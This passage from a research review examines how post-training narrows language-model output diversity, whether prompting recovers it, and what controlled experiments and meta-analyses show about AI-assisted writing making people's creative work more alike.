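| Technique | 22% | 32% | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Data structure | 10% | 18% | 23% | 16% | 80% |

Iterative generation more than doubled the share of problems on which the model used both general approaches, without naming either one. Jangra and Muresan conclude that such strategies are to some extent latent in the model. The large remaining gap for data structures suggests that the model treats a program as different once its overall method has changed, and makes its usual choices in the details. Iterative generation did not help Phi-4, a weaker model, which stayed at 25% for general approaches.

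The difference from the story results probably comes more from the tests than from the instruction. A contest problem has a few recognisable solutions, so a model that has used one can move to the next, but a story has no such list. Thennal and Hatzel also required the results to resemble human stories as readily as model-written ones, which is harder than increasing variety.

### Whether prompting can repair the loss

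Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training determines the loss of diversity and that changes at inference (when the model is in use) cannot repair it by themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that prompting reliably raises measured diversity. Both can be right, because Karouzos and colleagues compare a finished model with its base model, while Schaeffer and colleagues compare a finished model with itself under a plainer prompt. A prompt could double a finished model's diversity and still leave it less diverse than the base model.

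Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion is nevertheless broader than their experiment. The only change they tested at inference was suppressing the reasoning step. For temperature, they cite Verine and colleagues, who found that adjusting it cannot recover the diversity that training removes. Neither result covers prompts that ask for several answers or an unusual one. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this, and report that verbalized sampling recovered 66.8% of a base model's diversity and helped after every stage of post-training. This suggests that prompting can restore much of the diversity, but not all of it. A direct test would apply these prompts to the Olmo 3 checkpoints and use Karouzos and colleagues' measures.

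Whether the recovered variety is the model's own depends on the method. Let X be the prompt, chosen at random from a set, and Y the output. The entropy of the output splits into two parts:

H(Y) = H(Y|X) + I(X; Y)

For a prompt X and an output Y, H(Y|X) is the average variety under a single prompt, and the mutual information I(X; Y) is the variety that comes from changing the prompt. If a model writes three equally common plots under each of ten prompts, and no two prompts share a plot, it writes thirty different plots in total. A user who always sends the same prompt can get only three of them.

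The poet prompt is the same every time, so all the variety in its outputs belongs to H(Y|X) and can be credited to the model. Verbalized sampling also uses a fixed prompt, and the model writes all the alternatives. In the literary simulation, most of the variety seems to belong to I(X; Y), since one biography gave a narrow set of chapters and many biographies gave a wide one. The model still had to turn those biographies into different fiction, so it must have kept the ability to vary its writing. With dice, the model generates the options and random numbers select among them. Post-training seems to have reduced the model's tendency to use varied options much more than its ability to generate them.

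For somebody who types a bare request, the model's default output matters more than what it could produce with a better prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that companies can add instructions or rewrite prompts without involving the user. In their experiment, rewording prompts increased the variety within each model's answers more reliably than it increased the differences between models' average answers. A fixed hidden instruction would still give every user the same new set of probabilities, and some outputs would again be more likely than others. Giving each request a different random context would do more to keep different users' stories from resembling each other, but the company would choose the range of contexts.

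## Experiments with people who write with a model's help

The ideas a model suggests most often reach readers only if the people who use the model keep them. A writer can ignore a suggested lighthouse, or start from it and develop a different idea. To measure how much the similarity among a model's suggestions carries over into human work, researchers randomly assign people to write with or without its help. Random assignment means these experiments can show that the help caused a difference between the groups.

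### Better stories that are more alike

The best-known experiment is in Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story for young readers about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone, another could request one story idea from GPT-4 (now an old model), and a third could request up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and the writers could not copy and paste it. Of the writers who could request ideas, 88% did.

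Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had received ideas. Novelty ratings were 5.4% higher with access to one idea and 8.1% higher with access to five. Ratings of usefulness, which covered a story's suitability for its audience and its potential as a book, rose by 3.7% and 9.0% respectively. The gains went mostly to writers who had scored low on the Divergent Association Task, the test in which people list ten unrelated words. High scorers requested ideas just as often but gained almost nothing.

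The researchers then scored each story's similarity to the others in its group from 0 to 100, by comparing its embedding with the average of theirs. Access to one idea raised the similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of unaided stories covered a range of 8.1 points, so the increase was modest, at about a tenth of that range. The researchers did not ask readers whether they noticed it. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from using the model while the stories as a group lose variety.

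Every idea came from the same short request, with only the setting changed, and the writers could not edit that request. Writers who add their own details might receive more varied ideas, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary use.

### Essays written with a base model and a tuned one

An earlier experiment gives evidence about the cause. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 people with writing or copyediting experience through the freelancing website Upwork. In each session, a participant wrote three essays of about 300 words on different topics. They wrote one alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, which was tuned on human feedback. The order was random. The sessions produced 300 essays in all, with ten on each of ten topics in each setting.

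Writers could press a key to see five possible continuations of the essay, which they could accept, edit or reject. They accepted roughly 70% of the suggestions from each model. GPT-3 wrote 36% of the text in the essays written with its help, and InstructGPT wrote 32%.

To compare the content, the researchers had another model summarise each essay as a list of key points. The first row of the table shows how much the wording of these lists overlapped for essays on the same topic. The shares in the second row depend on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but InstructGPT had the lowest share at all four thresholds tested.

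| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word runs | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with InstructGPT had significantly more similar key points than essays written with GPT-3 or without a model. Essays written with GPT-3 did not differ significantly from those people wrote alone. Help from a model therefore does not necessarily make people's writing more alike, and the difference between the two models suggests that post-training is a cause. The task, continuing a text, also suited the base model better than the tasks in most comparisons.

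But GPT-3 falls between the other two settings on every measure in the table, so it may have had an effect too small for the study to detect. The 100 sessions came from only 38 people, but the main statistical tests treated the essays as independent. The experiment also used only one pair of commercial models, which may differ in more than their post-training. The Olmo 3 checkpoints are better evidence about the effect of post-training, although those studies did not involve human writers.

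The software recorded whether the person or the model wrote each character, so the researchers could trace the repetition. The phrases people wrote themselves were about as varied with either model as without one, and their own key points were as similar to one another with InstructGPT as with GPT-3. The extra similarity came mainly from InstructGPT's text. The overlap among its five suggestions at any one point averaged 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3.

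A calculation suggests why this large difference between the models had only a small effect on the essays. If a model writes a third of each essay, random passages from two essays will both be the model's work only one time in nine. If it writes two thirds, the figure is four in nine. A model's repetition should therefore show up much more strongly when people let the model write more.

### Similar ideas for different people

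In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) compared ChatGPT as a creative aid with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with instructions such as "Turn it upside down". They recruited 36 people and analysed the results of 33. Each person used both aids to brainstorm, for example about how to improve a stuffed toy or what would happen if gravity became very weak.

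The average distance between an idea and the centre of all participants' ideas was 0.24 with ChatGPT and 0.28 with the cards, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.038). Each person's ideas were about equally varied with either aid, but covered 27% more categories with ChatGPT. A user could therefore feel that ChatGPT had broadened their thinking, without seeing that other people were getting similar suggestions.

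Most participants (86%) pasted the task straight into ChatGPT, which probably made its answers more alike. The cards also came from one small deck, but Anderson and colleagues argue that a card takes more interpretation, which leaves more room for people to differ. The study had no unaided group, so the cards may have caused part of the gap by increasing variety.

In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) varied how much of the work people gave to the model. Participants from a class of 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story alone on the first day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the second. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three ways of sharing the second task with ChatGPT. Both similarity measures in the table compare a story with the average of the others in its group.

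| Who chose the ideas and outline | Who drafted and edited | Genre similarity | Story similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Student (first day) | 0.532 | 0.647 |
| Student | ChatGPT | 0.533 | 0.710 |
| Both | Both | 0.527 | 0.743 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.592 | 0.779 |

The range of genres narrowed only when ChatGPT chose the ideas. Stories were more similar overall in all three groups that used ChatGPT, even when students had planned the stories themselves. A likely reason is that ChatGPT's prose has a recognisable style, which also affects the embeddings.

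Students were randomly assigned to the three groups, so the differences among the groups are evidence of cause and effect. The comparison with the first day is weaker evidence, because everyone wrote alone first and may have become more practised or more tired. Students in the last group were told to approve or reject ChatGPT's work without adding ideas, so their stories are close to the model's own output.

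These stories did not improve in quality either. The change in the last group's ratings between the two days was 0.43 points less favourable, on a seven-point scale, than the change for the group that shared the work throughout. A loss of variety therefore does not always come with better writing.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), an experiment on metaphors, also found that diversity fell most where AI supplied the ideas. Groups of people from different language backgrounds kept their advantage in variety only when they continued to come up with their own metaphors.

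### The size of the effect

A meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using AI with people working alone. It found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity with AI use. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an increase of 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen piece of assisted work would score higher for similarity than a randomly chosen unaided piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

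An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger effect, a fall in diversity of 0.863 standard deviations. It covered only six experiments, and the estimate dropped to 0.656 without one outlier. The newer figure is based on more evidence, but an average over such different tasks and tools is a poor guide to any particular case.

The homogenising effect was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem than in more open tests, such as listing uses for an object. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, found no effect in an open test while people were receiving help. They asked 460 people for creative uses of objects such as a tyre or a shoe. One group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, another saw seven strategies for thinking of ideas, and a third had no help. The variety of ideas across people was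 similar in all three groups.

One reason may be that people made little use of the suggestions. Those who saw seven ideas submitted an average of about five each. On a five-point scale, their ideas scored nearly half a point lower for originality than GPT-4o's. Each person also saw a random selection from a longer list, so different people got different suggestions. The result does not contradict the other experiments, because repeated suggestions can make people's work more alike only if people adopt them.

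### After the help ends

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the help had a lasting effect. After a one-minute computer game, everyone listed uses for a new object without assistance. People who had earlier seen the strategies gave ideas that were more similar across the group. The paper does not report this effect for people who had seen GPT-4o's ideas.

The strategies followed SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist much older than language models. A teacher who gave everyone the same checklist might have produced the same result, so the experiment does not show that people picked up the model's own tendencies.

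Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students for longer. About half used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days, and the rest worked alone. Everyone then did similar tasks unaided on days 7 and 30. The table gives the average similarity between students' suggested uses for an object.

| Stage | Students who never had ChatGPT | Students who had used ChatGPT |
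|---|---|---|
| Day 1, before any help | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2 to 6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7, no help | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, no help | 0.33 | 0.39 |

By day 7, the ChatGPT group's ideas were no longer rated significantly better than the other group's. They were still slightly more alike, though most of that gap had disappeared. Oddly, the similarity gap then doubled by day 30, even though the students had received no further help from the experiment. Each unaided test used only one object, so the increase may reflect the choice of object or chance.

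The reported significance is also hard to interpret, because each student appears in many of the pairs compared. The day-30 test was a follow-up survey done outside the laboratory, so some students might have used ChatGPT again. But if many had, their ideas should also have received better ratings, and Liu and colleagues report no significant improvement.

The meta-analysis likewise found signs that similarity persists, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary because it comes from few studies (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). They also found that real-world work, such as essays and artworks, became slightly less diverse after AI tools became common. These before-and-after comparisons cover more realistic writing, but they lack random assignment, so other changes over the same years could have contributed.

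### Short tasks, shared assistants and older models

The experiments show that a model can make people's work more alike, but they cover a narrow range of conditions. Participants wrote for between a few minutes and less than two hours. A novelist who revises for months might remove the model's ideas or accept many more of them. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises existing studies for testing only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users.

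In most of these experiments, everyone who got help used the same model. People outside the laboratory use different models, but Wenger and Kenett's finding that models resemble each other suggests that this will add only a little variety. Giving one model several personas may add more. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) builds on Doshi and Hauser's experiment and reports that varied personas can reduce the similarity. This fits Wilkens's result that GPT-5 wrote more varied chapters when given different author biographies.

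The experiments also used old models. Even Hosanagar and Ahn's, published in November 2026, used ChatGPT 3.5. Thennal and Hatzel found that newer leading models still write stories that are much more alike than human stories are, so there is no reason to assume the problem has gone away. But people may use newer models differently, for example by holding longer conversations or letting the model write more of the text.

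There is especially little evidence on professional writers. The freelancers who wrote the essays had relevant experience, and ten of the 33 people in the card experiment worked in creative jobs, but neither study tested novelists or poets on their own projects. The high scorers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment had less to gain from a model's ideas, and the same may be true of professionals. Professionals might still use a model's ideas, since those high scorers requested them as often as everyone else.
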